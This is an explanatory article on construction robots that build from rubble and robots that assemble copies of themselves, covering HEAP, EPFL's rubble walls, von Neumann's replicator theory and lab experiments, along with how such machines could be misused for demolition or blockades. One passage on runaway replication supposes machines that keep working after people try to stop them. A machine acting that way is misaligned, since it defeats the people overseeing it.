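# Self-replicating and rubble-processing construction robots: how they could be turned to harm, and what restrains them

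## The machines and the ways they could do harm

A construction robot is a machine that digs, demolishes, sorts or builds under partial or full computer control, such as an excavator that cuts a trench to a programmed depth. A self-replicating machine produces working copies of itself, which can produce more copies. No machine known by December 2026 makes copies of itself from rubble, but engineers have demonstrated building from rubble and something close to self-copying in separate machines. The doctoral thesis *Autonomous Dry Stone* (2023) describes how HEAP, an excavator at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, stacked boulders and demolition concrete into walls. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot at Columbia University in New York gathered loose modules, the standard units of its own body, and joined them into a second robot of the same design. HEAP cannot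 make another excavator, and the Columbia robot cannot make the modules it assembles.

The nearest approach also comes from Columbia, whose engineering school describes robots that grow and repair themselves with material from their surroundings or from other robots. The robots are built from Truss Links, which are bar-shaped magnetic modules that lengthen and shorten. The material they take in is more Truss Links, so they could not use broken brick.

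None of the harm that construction machines have done so far required them to replicate themselves or process rubble. Armies were using bulldozers with drivers in the cab to flatten houses long before anyone could steer one from another town. So some of the dangers are documented, while others are projections from laboratory work.

### Who is driving

In remote operation, a person at a distance makes the decisions and the machine carries them out, as with a radio-controlled car. "Autonomous" here means that the machine chooses its own movements to complete a task that a person has set, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a floor.

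The same machine can be driven remotely or work autonomously. Panda is a robotics kit that Israel Aerospace Industries installs on the D9, a heavy armoured bulldozer. According to Ynetnews' *Meet Panda, IDF’s driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire* (2026), an operator can drive the bulldozer with a tablet and a controller resembling a PlayStation's, or can assign it a mission, such as clearing a route or raising an earth barrier to set dimensions, and let the computer control its movements. Even when the bulldozer works autonomously, an officer has decided where the barrier will go and whom it will cut off.

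A single job can also combine the two modes. Vision Systems Design reports that when HEAP built its retaining wall, it picked up, scanned and placed the stones by itself, while a person drove the excavator. Asking which steps a machine performs alone is therefore more useful than asking whether the machine as a whole is autonomous.

### Copying, rearranging and manufacturing

A self-replicating machine makes copies of itself that can make further copies, as yeast cells do in bread dough. A self-reconfiguring robot rearranges its own modules into another shape, like a toy truck that folds into a figure. The "legged metamachines" of Northwestern University, which Howard describes in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you* (2026), are self-reconfiguring. They consist of ball-shaped modules, each with its own motor, battery and computer. Linked together, the modules walk,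 run and take new shapes, and can look alarmingly alive, but they don't make new modules.

Manufacturing is the easier thing to confuse with copying. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH began production at a plant in Liuzhou that, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. UBTECH's own wheeled robots unstack, load and carry materials there beside human staff, hence the slogan "robots making robots". The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, cautions that no humanoid there assembles another from start to finish. People, robot arms and special-purpose machines do much of the precise assembly, and batteries, motors, bearings and sensors come from a national supply chain. (The output figures are also design targets, which the plant has yet to sustain over a year.)

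Even so, Liuzhou has made part of the older literature out of date. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, described factories where robots construct robots as science fiction. But the plant cannot replicate itself, because its finished robots could not start a second plant if they were left alone in an empty field.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s what closing that loop takes, and *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) restates the argument. Write $d_X$ for a complete description of some machine $X$. A constructor, $A$, reads $d_X$ and builds $X$. A copier, $B$, reads $d_X$ and produces a second $d_X$. Combine the two into one machine, $D$, and it turns out both the product and the product's instructions:

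$$(D, d_X) \to (X, d_X)$$

Now give $D$ the description of itself:

$$(D, d_D) \to (D, d_D)$$

The offspring has a body and a description, so it can build another copy in turn. The constructor $A$ alone, given $d_A$, will also build another $A$, but the new one has no instructions and can't build a further copy unless somebody supplies them. The paper does not count that as self-reproduction.

Von Neumann's proof concerns cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by fixed rules, where raw material and power are freely available. A physical replicator has to find both. A workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can cut nearly all the parts for another like it, but people must direct the cutting, assemble the parts and pay for the electricity.

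In the Columbia experiment, a robot assembled another robot from complete modules, each with two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets at its ends. A person watching the robot commanded it to step forward, turn left or turn right until it had docked with five spare modules. The new modules then folded from a flat layout into a body, and a programmed movement broke the magnetic bond between the two robots. The offspring turned on command. Zhang and colleagues report one success with this five-module body and one with a three-module body. They have not tested whether an offspring can build a robot of its own, so the experiment has not shown self-replication in the sense of making a copy that can make further copies. The assembler robots that MIT News describes are made of the same units as the structures they build, and they also start from manufactured parts.

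The distinction matters because each new true replicator is another producer, so output can grow with every copy. A plant that finishes a robot every ten minutes will keep the same rate unless its owners build another plant. Gershenson and Čejková use the term "maker-replicators" for machines that produce both goods and copies of themselves. A robot that built walls and copies of itself from rubble would be one, but the category is still theoretical.

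### From useful work to coercion

Dual use is the capacity of a technology made for a beneficial purpose to serve a military or harmful one. A hobby drone, for example, can film a wedding or drop a grenade. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. Export-control officials now apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin prefer a broader definition that includes any harmful use the developers did not intend, and they add that military use is not necessarily misuse. Panda illustrates this last point. Its project head told Ynetnews that vehicles had come back from battle with the driver's compartment destroyed by direct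 hits, and that remote or autonomous control had prevented deaths.

Construction machines are an unusually clear example of dual use. A bulldozer, unlike a drone that carries a grenade, needs no added weapon to do harm. The blade that clears a collapsed building after an earthquake can also demolish a standing one.

The harm at issue is mostly coercion, which Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is sometimes hard to tell whether earlier writers meant by the word anything different from violence, punishment or compulsion. For construction machines, a workable test is whether somebody is using damage, or the threat of it, to control what other people do. By this test, a crew that knocks down a house to make the neighbours leave has coerced them, but a crew that knocks down the wrong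 house by mistake has done serious harm without coercing anyone.

The bluntest form of coercion is demolition, which forces a family out and destroys the place they might return to. Blocking a road takes less effort and can reach more people. An earth bank or a trench across the only route into a village lets whoever owns the bulldozer decide who gets to the hospital or the fields, and demand something in exchange for reopening the road. A continuous barrier around a settlement, with one gap in it, goes further by giving whoever controls the gap control over everyone inside. The threat alone is often enough, and residents may leave their homes because a bulldozer is idling at the end of the street.

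Robots that stack rubble probably add little to the existing means of blocking a road. The robotic excavator HEAP placed about one boulder every twelve minutes at its fastest, and a bulldozer could probably push a usable bank of earth across a lane in the time HEAP takes to place a few stones. Rubble walls would matter more if the robot's owner wanted a lasting barrier or had no concrete.

Distance is the more important change. A driver in a cab can be shot at, and the people in front of the blade can plead with him, stand in his way or identify him afterwards. Remote operation removes all of that exposure. The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines* reports that the Israeli army has had the robotic D9 in service since 2022 and has used it heavily in the past three years of war, and that a recent modification lets operators control it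 from tens of kilometres away instead of three to five. Whether distance makes commanders more willing to order demolitions is an open question, and it is easy to read too much into the available reports. For instance, The New Arab's *Israeli army unveils new robotic system for attacks on southern Lebanon* mentions both driverless D9s and dozens of razed towns and villages, but does not attribute the razing to the robots.

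### Three routes to harm

An owner can redirect a machine to do harm, and this is the best documented of the three routes. A commander, a ministry or a company makes the decision, and the machine needs no new ability because it is already built to push, dig and lift. Technical locks offer little protection, since the owner holds the keys or can pay someone to remove the lock. Other people can stop an owner, including operators who refuse, courts, and suppliers who will not sell or repair machines. Remotely operated vehicles now generally need one operator each, but Ynetnews reports that Israel Aerospace Industries is developing a system that lets one person supervise a whole group of vehicles, including bulldozers. If it works, an order to clear a district will need the cooperation of fewer people.

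Outsiders can adapt machines or hijack them. In either case, the person who decides to do harm is someone the maker never dealt with, and the machine's owner, if there is one, may be a victim too. Adaptation means getting hold of a machine and modifying it, which takes money, parts and some skill. Drones are the precedent. Righetti and Boulanin describe how the Islamic State and other armed groups have for almost a decade turned commercial drones and free control software into weapons. They argue that any motivated individual or group could build a mobile weapon, unlike a nuclear or biological one. Restricting sales can slow adaptation, but it cannot recall software that is already public. An excavator is harder to buy quietly than a drone and much harder to hide, but it needs less modification to be dangerous.

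Hijacking means taking control of a machine without its owner's permission. A hijacker needs a connection to the machine and either a flaw to exploit or a stolen password. The remedies are security updates, proper authentication, and a stop button on the machine that no radio command can override. These are ordinary measures, but many developers neglect them. Righetti and Boulanin cite a finding that most users of ROS, open software that many robots run on, admit they invest too little in security.

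A machine can also depart from its purpose without anyone directing it to. No one chooses the harm when it happens, although people decided earlier what task to set and which limits to build in. In the milder version, the machine needs only to be autonomous and heavy. An excavator might start digging into an occupied ruin, for example, because its software classed the building as a heap of rubble. That would be an accident rather than coercion, because no one would be making a demand. A person with a stop button could end it, as could a sensor that halts the machine when someone comes near.

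Runaway copying is the more dramatic version, and it would require much more of the machines. They would have to find energy, make or obtain every part and keep working after people tried to stop them. Hod Lipson, who leads the Columbia work on self-reproducing robots, says in the Science News Explores article *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* that runaway replication is not an issue while people have to build the parts. He expects hard questions if robots ever make their own parts from collected materials, including how to ensure that the machines' goals match human values. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins says in the same article that a robot takeover "doesn't keep me up at night," but he doubts that anyone could write guidelines for every situation a robot will meet.

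Self-replication would also make the other two routes worse. An army whose machines copied themselves from debris would not depend on a manufacturer that might refuse to sell. A hijacker who altered the instructions in one replicator would alter them in all its descendants, since a replicator copies its instructions along with its body. Both cases assume a machine that can make its own parts. The Columbia robot cannot, so it stops multiplying when people stop supplying modules.

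## How robots build with rubble and stone

Unlike the Columbia robot, HEAP needs no manufactured modules. It makes do with boulders and broken concrete, which are easier to come by but harder to build with. No two pieces are alike, so nobody can program the position of each one in advance. A machine that lays standard blocks avoids this problem. Hadrian X, a truck-mounted robot from the Australian company FBR, lays up to 360 blocks an hour with a crew of two, by the maker's figures in La República's *Más de 300 ladrillos por hora* (2026). HEAP places about five stones an hour at best. (The gap is narrower by weight. HEAP's stones average about a tonne, so it can place around five tonnes an hour, while 360 of the heaviest blocks Hadrian X can handle would come to 16 tonnes.)

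### What rubble consists of

Demolition debris is usually mostly concrete, mixed with metal, wood and whatever else the building contained. Grangeot, Bastien-Masse and colleagues (2025), in *Large Concrete Rubble as a New Structural Construction Material*, describe concrete as the world's most wasted material by volume, after excavated soil. The mix varies with the building, and recycling centres combine loads from many sites.

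For a robot, the shape of the pieces matters more than the proportions. Concrete fragments smaller than about ten centimetres tend to be irregular on every side. Larger ones usually have at least one flat face or straight edge, and often two parallel faces. Grangeot and colleagues consider slabs 17 to 30 centimetres thick and 50 to 200 centimetres long, which would weigh from about 50 kilograms to two tonnes.

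Old concrete is often still strong, because owners mostly demolish buildings they no longer need, not ones that are failing. Samples from three pieces withstood an average pressure of 58 megapascals, which would be respectable for new structural concrete. But demolition cuts the steel bars inside, so a piece that resists crushing may still break when bent or pulled. Rubble therefore suits walls, arches and foundations better than beams. Little rubble is used this way at present. David Chipperfield Architects, which has studied rubble construction with the University of Stuttgart, notes that recycled rubble often ends up as backfill.

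### One stone at a time

Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues described HEAP's routine in a 2020 paper, *Autonomous Dry Stone*, which has the same title as the later thesis. HEAP is a commercial 12-tonne excavator on four wheeled legs. The team added computer-controlled hydraulics, satellite positioning and lidar, which uses a laser to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces.

The excavator first maps the site. It drives around and swings its cab while two lidars on the roof scan the surroundings. Software joins the scans into a three-dimensional map, leaving out points that belong to the machine's own arm and legs. Because the stones lie loosely spread on the ground, the software can remove the ground surface from the map and treat each remaining cluster of points as one stone. For a later version, Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for robotic excavation and dry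 stone construction using on-site materials*, trained the software on real and simulated data to pick out individual stones.

A cluster gives only a rough outline of the stone, but that is enough to plan a first grasp. HEAP picks the stone up in a two-jawed gripper and turns it in front of the lidars. Software then deletes the gripper from the scan and joins the views into a closed surface. In *Grasping and Object Reorientation for Autonomous Construction of Stone Structures*, Wermelinger, Johns and colleagues (2021) report that 82.2% of first grasps succeeded during construction of a wall of more than a hundred boulders. When a stone slipped, the machine located it again and planned another grasp.

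The closed surface also yields the stone's weight and centre of gravity. For a stone of uniform density $\rho$ that occupies a volume $V$, the mass $m$ and the centre of gravity $\mathbf{c}$ are

$$m = \rho V, \qquad \mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{V}\int_V \mathbf{x}\, dV$$

so the centre of gravity is just the average position of all the points inside the stone. These are estimates, and ETH Zurich's *Autonomous excavator constructs a six-metre-high dry-stone wall* calls the weight approximate. A concrete fragment with a lump of steel at one end would balance somewhere else.

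The planner then has to find a place for the stone, which is the hardest computation. A designer has already specified the outer faces of the finished wall. The planner tries positions along the top edge of the unfinished wall, looking for one where the stone will be stable, leave little empty space beneath it, and have an exposed face close to the intended surface. It runs fast geometric checks before slow ones, so it rejects most bad candidates quickly. The 2020 version took about a minute per stone on a laptop. According to the thesis *Autonomous Dry Stone*, the later planner also adjusts each promising candidate for a closer fit, tests it in a physics simulation, and passes it to a trained classifier that predicts whether the placement will work.

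HEAP then plans an arm movement that will not hit the wall, and lowers the stone. If the gripper is holding the stone by a side that has to face the wall, the machine first sets the stone down in a different orientation and picks it up again. Jud, Kerscher and colleagues (2021) report in *HEAP* that an ordinary placement takes about 700 seconds, and one where the stone needs flipping takes about 1,300.

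Stones settle as the gripper lets go, so the excavator scans the wall again and matches the stone's known shape to the new scan to find where it ended up. It plans the next placement only after this check, because stone is rigid and one badly seated piece pushes the next out of position. An earlier laboratory robot, mentioned in the 2020 paper, stacked stones without correcting for settling. It could build walls up to four courses high, with a success rate of 40%.

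Planning this way also makes the computation easier. *Learning to Build* (2026) notes that finding a workable order for assembling a stable structure is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A robot may also be unable to reach a position where the piece would have been stable. HEAP avoids the full search by looking for one good placement at a time, but this means nobody knows beforehand exactly where each stone will go.

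### The walls HEAP built

After a trial wall of 40 stones, the team built a freestanding wall in August 2020. It was 10 metres long, 1.7 metres thick and 4 metres high, and used 109 of the 131 boulders and concrete blocks that HEAP had scanned. The pieces weighed 1,030 kilograms on average, and the heaviest weighed more than two tonnes. HEAP placed the pieces with a mean error of about 13 centimetres. Vision Systems Design gives a rate of 17.4 minutes per stone. That comes to about 32 hours of work, spread over two weeks.

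The stacking was autonomous, but accounts differ on whether anyone was in the cab. Vision Systems Design reports that it was empty, while Jud and colleagues write that in all of HEAP's applications operators sat in the cab for safety but did not interact with the machine.

The later retaining wall was a much bigger job. It is 65.5 metres long, 1.8 metres thick and 6 metres high, and contains 938 pieces of natural stone and reclaimed concrete. It stands in a park at Oberglatt, Switzerland, beside 665 square metres of terraces that HEAP also shaped. Equipment World's *Autonomous Excavator Builds Stone Retaining Wall (Video)* gives 21 minutes per stone including scanning, or 12.2 minutes without it, compared with about 11 for a skilled human operator. At 21 minutes each, 938 stones would take roughly 330 hours.

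The comparison between HEAP and a human operator slightly favors the human. The researchers point out that a human usually needs string and paint marks to follow, and often one or two helpers on the ground to wedge in small stones and soil by hand. HEAP needed neither, but it did not save the cost of a driver, because a person in the cab drove it between tasks and dealt with falling stones.

### What has followed

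Jud and colleagues predicted in 2021 that robots would soon take over repetitive, well-controlled jobs, such as digging a pipeline trench many kilometres long through a desert. They wrote that in unpredictable work, a human could reason a way out where a robot "would simply be stuck." Their prediction has held up well. Robots were already digging at close to human speed by 2023. *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (Terenzi and Hutter, 2023) described an excavator that dug a large pit by itself at about 30 seconds per scoop.

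Investment has also gone into digging. Johns, Jud and Hutter founded Gravis Robotics, which sells a kit of sensors and software that makes existing excavators autonomous. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank* that, according to the company, the software works on machines from Caterpillar, John Deere, Volvo, JCB and Hitachi, among others. Moneycab's *Gravis Robotics wird zum neuesten Einhorn Europas* lists the machines' tasks as driving, trenching, mass excavation, loading trucks and managing stockpiles, but does not include building stone walls.

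In 2026, one of these machines started work on a trench 300 metres long, six metres wide and three metres deep at a former quarry in Tuggen, Switzerland, with nobody in the cab or steering remotely. According to Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving*, a technical supervisor watches over it, and it runs on the owner's private land because the rules for public spaces are still unclear.

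Later research on boulders has put less emphasis on precision. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) describes 12-ton excavators that learn to dig out rocks 40 to 70 centimetres across with standard tools. The software uses only 20 lidar points and reacts to the soil's resistance, whereas HEAP needs a detailed scan of every stone to build a wall.

### Rubble walls without a special robot

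Grangeot, Wang and Beyer (2024), researchers at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, wanted a method that ordinary builders could afford. In *Rising from rubble*, they replaced HEAP's lidar with photographs and its excavator with an overhead crane they had fitted with digital sensors. A robot arm still drilled the holes for lifting. This simpler equipment was enough because large pieces of demolition concrete are mostly flat, and a flat piece's outline and thickness describe it fairly well.

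The system sets a slab's angle by choosing the point it hangs from. A hanging object comes to rest with its centre of gravity directly below that point. So the software rotates the slab's outline to its planned position in the wall, draws a vertical line through the centre of gravity, and marks where the line crosses the upper edge. The robot arm drills there, a lifting eye goes into the hole, and the slab swings to the correct angle as the crane raises it. Large slabs get two holes in case one anchor fails.

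In their 2025 test, Grangeot and colleagues photographed 36 pieces from a bin holding 15 tonnes of rubble from a recycling centre. Software generated 138 possible layouts, and the team ranked the best of them by how little empty space they left and how well the joints would carry a load. The wall they built was 2.7 metres long, 2.25 metres high and 32 centimetres thick. It contained 14 large pieces, all within 4.8 centimetres of their planned positions. One slab had to go in upside down, because the photograph had not captured an uneven edge that would have made it unstable.

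One worker took 39.7 hours to build the wall, averaging just 0.15 square metres an hour. Placing the 14 slabs took only 1.6 hours, while filling the gaps by hand with smaller rubble took 23.6 hours. So the digital tools sped up a part of the job that was already short.

The wall withstood 1,765 kilonewtons, about the weight of 180 tonnes, which was the most the test rig could apply. That is a pressure of 2.04 megapascals, about twice the 0.98 that the team calculated for the ground floor of a residential building. Swiss rules for irregular masonry divide the tested strength by 2.5, which leaves 0.82 megapascals, slightly less than the ground floor needs. But because the wall didn't break, the test didn't establish its full strength. The team expects that to be 3 to 8 megapascals, which would be enough even after that division.

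The method has since moved into factories. Concrete Plant International's *Reusing large concrete rubble for load-bearing structures with minimal environmental impact* describes wall panels that workers assemble on a tilting table from slabs scanned with a smartphone. The team built a two-storey demonstrator this way. It also took apart a tower of such panels and reused them in a public pavilion in Lausanne, according to EPFL's *Re:bble Pavilion*. Concrete Plant International (2026) reports that projects in Barcelona, Brussels, Paris and several other cities have adopted the system, although engineers still need to test how the walls perform under off-centre and sideways loads.

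### Robots that sort demolition waste

EPFL's team took its slabs from a pile that contained only concrete. To build straight from a demolition site, a machine would also have to separate concrete from pipes, timber and cable. Sorting robots do this in recycling plants, using cameras to identify each piece by colour, texture and shape and an arm to pick it out.

The Construction Index describes two such systems from the American company AMP Robotics and the Japanese company Ryohshin. One handles pieces of up to 40 kilograms and processes up to 25 tonnes an hour. The other picks 160 smaller pieces a minute and processes up to ten tonnes an hour. These are the developers' maximum figures and don't include an error rate. Even the stronger system could not lift the smallest slab that EPFL considered.

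Error rates are available for other kinds of waste. *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026) cites a sorting accuracy of up to 99% for AMP's robots on recyclables. Handling is less reliable. In *ROBOCYCLE* (2026), Hilario-Cruz, García-González and colleagues describe a two-armed robot they built for household recycling, which grasped objects successfully 90.3% of the time and completed 84.3% of its tasks.

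Demolition debris is probably harder, since it is heavier and more varied. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) names reliable identification of materials as the main challenge for sorting robots. Shape is also a problem on building sites. Wang found in *The development and evaluation of an on-site construction and demolition waste recycling robot* (2021) that the usual ways of picking up objects sometimes failed on small pieces and more often on oddly shaped ones. Pipes and cables needed their own picking strategies.

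### Which abilities would transfer to harmful use

Earth-moving robots could be turned to harm with almost no changes. The user of a digging planner specifies a shape, and the software calculates how to dig it in the same way whether the trench will hold a pipe or close a road. A trench as wide and deep as the one at Tuggen would stop nearly any vehicle.

Digging also takes less skill and fewer people than it used to. At a trade show in Las Vegas in March 2026, a 13-ton excavator went from manned to autonomous operation within minutes, and a visitor who volunteered directed it to dig a trench, according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026). Johns says in Moneycab that he wants one operator to be able to run several machines. Fewer people could then refuse an order, as with the group control that Israel Aerospace Industries is developing.

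Nor would a hostile setting necessarily stop the work. Jud and colleagues built a second HEAP with steel armour and explosion-proof glass at the front, and an operator used it remotely to dig a 200-metre cable trench through soil full of live Second World War ammunition. It was a safety measure, and it kept workers away from the explosives. The same equipment would protect an operator who was digging where people did not want him to. (The research arm of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, was among HEAP's funders.)

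The hardware of these robots transfers completely to demolition, because excavators with crushers or hammers already do most of Europe's concrete demolition, but their autonomy transfers poorly. HEAP's stone planner needs rigid objects that the machine can pick up, turn around and scan, and a building being demolished doesn't provide them. Jud and colleagues expected a robot to get stuck in work full of surprises, and demolition is close to that kind of work. Someone who didn't care whether debris fell on people could accept a much cruder system, but for now a remote operator would be simpler and probably better.

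The HEAP excavator is less suited to building barriers than its walls might suggest. It needs stones spread out where it can scan them, and a person has driven it between tasks on a working site. Its positioning relies heavily on satellite corrections sent over a network, so jamming could spoil the precision it needs to build a wall. The walls also contain no mortar, and another excavator could take them apart. The boulder-digging research is more worrying in this respect, because a crude barrier can be made by moving rocks quickly without fitting them together.

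Stacking would make more sense where other materials are scarce. In *Autonomous construction of lunar infrastructure with in-situ boulders*, Walther, Johns and colleagues (2024) calculated that building blast shields on the Moon from unprocessed boulders would take about a hundredth of the energy of other methods that use local material. An army on Earth with plenty of time but no concrete could make the same energy saving.

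EPFL's method would be of little use to anyone in a hurry, because it requires a crane, many hours of handwork and time for the mortar to harden. The finished panels are portable, but nobody has yet shown how well they withstand sideways loads, as a barrier must. The sorting robots, including Wang's mobile prototype, which patrols building sites and picks up scattered waste, could at most supply material to other machines. They would not bring self-replication much closer either, because they can separate steel from concrete but can't turn the steel into a gear. Closure, the share of its own parts that a machine can make from local material, is zero for all of these machines.

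## How a machine builds another machine

A robot that could turn scrap steel into gears would still need instructions for which gears to make and how to fit them together, and so would the robots it built. Von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could pass on such instructions. The robots that laboratories have built since then mostly address the physical problems of collecting parts, joining them firmly and releasing the result.

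### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's lecture *The general and logical theory of automata* begins with a stock of elementary parts. He reckoned that about a dozen kinds would do, and he imagined them floating in large numbers in a reservoir, with the machine among them. Besides the constructor $A$ and the copier $B$, the machine needs a controller, $C$, to make the other two act in the right order. The whole machine is

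$$D = A + B + C$$

and it has a slot that holds a description. With $d_D$, the description of $D$, in the slot, one cycle of reproduction runs as follows:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads $d_D$, takes parts from the reservoir and builds a second $D$. The new machine is complete, but its slot is empty.
2. The controller starts the copier, which produces a second $d_D$.
3. The controller puts the new $d_D$ into the empty slot.
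4. The controller separates the two machines and sets the new one loose.

The machine uses the same description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions for building the offspring, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Without a copy of the description, the offspring could not build anything.

The copier is necessary because the constructor cannot build the description by following that same description. The description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having $d_D$ describe only $D$, the machine with the empty slot. $D$ already exists when the copying starts, and adding $d_D$ to it does not change its design.

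*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that von Neumann knew his scheme was not the simplest way for a machine to replicate. He wanted a machine that could evolve, so its offspring had to inherit changes in the instructions. A robot can copy its body by much cruder means, as the robots in the experiments below do.

Von Neumann also showed that a replicator could make other things. Suppose the description covers both $D$ and some further product, $F$:

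$$(D, d_{D+F}) \to (D, d_{D+F}) + F$$

Each cycle now produces a copy of the machine and one $F$, which could be a section of wall. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, describes this design as the first maker-replicator. If someone changed only the $F$ part of the description, the machine would still reproduce but would build something else.

Decades passed before anyone ran a complete version, even in software. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, described a program in which a machine reads its instruction tape twice, once to copy it and once to build from it. The machine's body occupied 6,329 cells of the grid and its tape 145,315, about 23 times as many. The machine needed about 63 billion steps to copy itself, too many for the computers of the time, and the program's creators published it without having seen it finish.

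In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) simulated small machines made of five types of block, some of which expand to push their neighbours while others glue them together. A sorting machine identifies each type by the grooves on its underside, and a building machine assembles the blocks in the order that a coded strip specifies. The simulation leaves out much of what makes the job hard for real robots, which topple over and break at the joints. Its blocks float without gravity or drag, never rotate, and never come apart once glued.

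In his lecture, von Neumann noted that the list of parts could shrink to a single kind if each part could do a great many things, but he preferred a compromise in which no part was too complicated. Most builders of self-copying robots have instead used complicated parts, putting a motor, a computer and often a battery into every module. The robot then does little more than stack or dock the modules, and the difficult manufacturing happens somewhere else.

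### Cornell's stack of cubes

In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) described an early self-replicating robot that they built with Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University. The robot was a tower of four identical cubes, each about ten centimetres across. Each cube was cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel, so the tower could bend over, pick up a loose cube and set it down elsewhere. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, it built a second tower in two and a half minutes, with the unfinished copy helping.

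The robot could work without anyone steering it because each new cube appeared in a known place, which let it repeat a fixed series of movements. The original caption, which pmokeefe (2005) quotes in the blog post *Robotics*, mentions no human intervention except to restock two feeding points. The robot drew its power from contacts in the table, as *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) explains, and could not have copied itself on an ordinary floor.

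Each cube carried a processor with the full instructions for replication, so the machine did not need von Neumann's copier, the component that duplicates the instructions for the new machine.

### MIT's assemblers

The Center for Bits and Atoms at MIT took up self-copying machines through its work on construction robots. Its robots crawl like inchworms over a lattice of identical blocks, called voxels, and add new ones. As the structure grows, each robot has to carry its blocks farther. Once the structure passes a certain size, it may be quicker to pause construction and build another robot, or a bigger one that can carry more.

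Amira Abdel-Rahman and her colleagues worked on that decision in 2022, and their advances were mostly in software. A user enters a shape, and the program works out where each block should go. The algorithms also address when to build more robots, how big to make them and how to keep them from colliding (MIT News, *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures*). *Recursive Robotic Assemblers* (Smith, 2023) cites the resulting simulations as evidence that robots can build large structures more efficiently if they also build more robots.

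The physical robots of 2022 could walk and place blocks, but accounts conflict on whether they could build each other. Abdel-Rahman told The Indian Express (*Scientists inch closer to robots that can build almost anything*) that the robot could assemble other robots, even ones bigger than itself. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the center, told MIT News that the team was "almost — but not quite" at the point where one robot makes another that walks away. His account describes the hardware more accurately, since Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024) write in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* that the earlier robots' magnetic joints were too weak for them to reproduce.

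In their 2024 paper, they replaced the magnets with solder and reported the physical test. The robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. Each module combines a motor with a hollow frame of circuit boards, which carries power and data as well as weight.

To build a second robot, the first one stands on a base plate while a person feeds it finished modules, one at a time. It swings round, grips a module and places it on the growing stack. Small magnets and shaped edges pull the module into line, which makes up for the robot's imprecision. Resistors on the circuit board then melt a solder with a low melting point, which sets into a joint that conducts electricity and bears load. Melting and cooling take about six minutes per joint, so soldering alone would take around 42 minutes for a robot with eight modules and seven joints.

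The first module must contain the new robot's main controller. A person then has to wire in a power supply before the stacking can continue. After that, the new robot runs its own heaters, so it solders itself together as the first robot adds modules. Near the end, the first robot can no longer reach the top of the stack, so the unfinished robot bends over to accept the next module and then moves out of the way, much as Cornell's half-built tower helped its builder.

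A central computer plans the movements and sends them to the robots over Wi-Fi. Smith and colleagues compare this to a computer-controlled milling machine running its code. The comparison fits because the robot cannot detect when something has gone wrong. When they walked a robot back and forth along a beam, 7.1% of its steps failed. If failures were independent, the robot would have slightly less than an even chance of taking ten steps without a failure.

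The two robots then built a small cantilevered beam, passing blocks from one to the other, and the beam held one robot's weight. The paper does not report the second robot building a third.

The blocks in the beam were aluminium frames without electronics. The faces cost less than 30 cents each when the team ordered 250 at a time, so the six faces of a block cost less than two dollars. Of the laboratory systems, this one is the closest to a maker-replicator, because one robot builds both structures and another robot. But the robot needs different parts for each job, and it can't make the elbows for a new robot from aluminium blocks.

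### Columbia's "robot metabolism"

Lipson's group, now at Columbia, has since concentrated on growth and repair. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, set two criteria for what they mean by the term:

- The robot must grow by its own abilities, without active physical support from any outside system. The only helpers it may have are robots made from the same components.
- It may take in only energy and material, and the material must come as robots or robot parts. Nobody may supply a new type of component.

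These rules restrict only physical help, so they exclude a factory arm that bolts on a new leg but allow a person at a keyboard to make the decisions. People operated the Truss Links in every physical experiment, choosing commands for individual modules or starting short programmed routines for crawling and toppling.

A Truss Link weighs 280 grams and is 28 centimetres long when contracted. Two motors can stretch it to 43 centimetres. Each end holds a magnetic sphere that rotates freely, so links can join at a wide range of angles. Fully contracting an end pulls the magnet inside and breaks the connection. Each link has its own batteries and small computer, and its materials cost more than $200.

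The main experiment used seven links on a sloping, carpeted track:

1. Three links joined into a triangle and another three into a three-pointed star. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but either of these shapes can steer.
2. The triangle connected to the star, making a diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid whose six edges are the six links.
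4. The tetrahedron toppled its way to the seventh link, picked it up and used it as a walking stick. Wyder and colleagues call the result a ratchet tetrahedron.

The walking stick made the tetrahedron 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. That works out at roughly 18 centimetres a minute instead of 11. The robot actually covered less ground with each step, but it took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36. Its speed also varied far more, because it tended to turn away from the slope and drift sideways. (The measurements leave out stretches in which a robot got stuck.)

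Growth did not make the robot faster at every stage. The triangle was much slower than a single link because it was heavier and its links met the ground at awkward angles, but it gained the ability to go around an obstacle.

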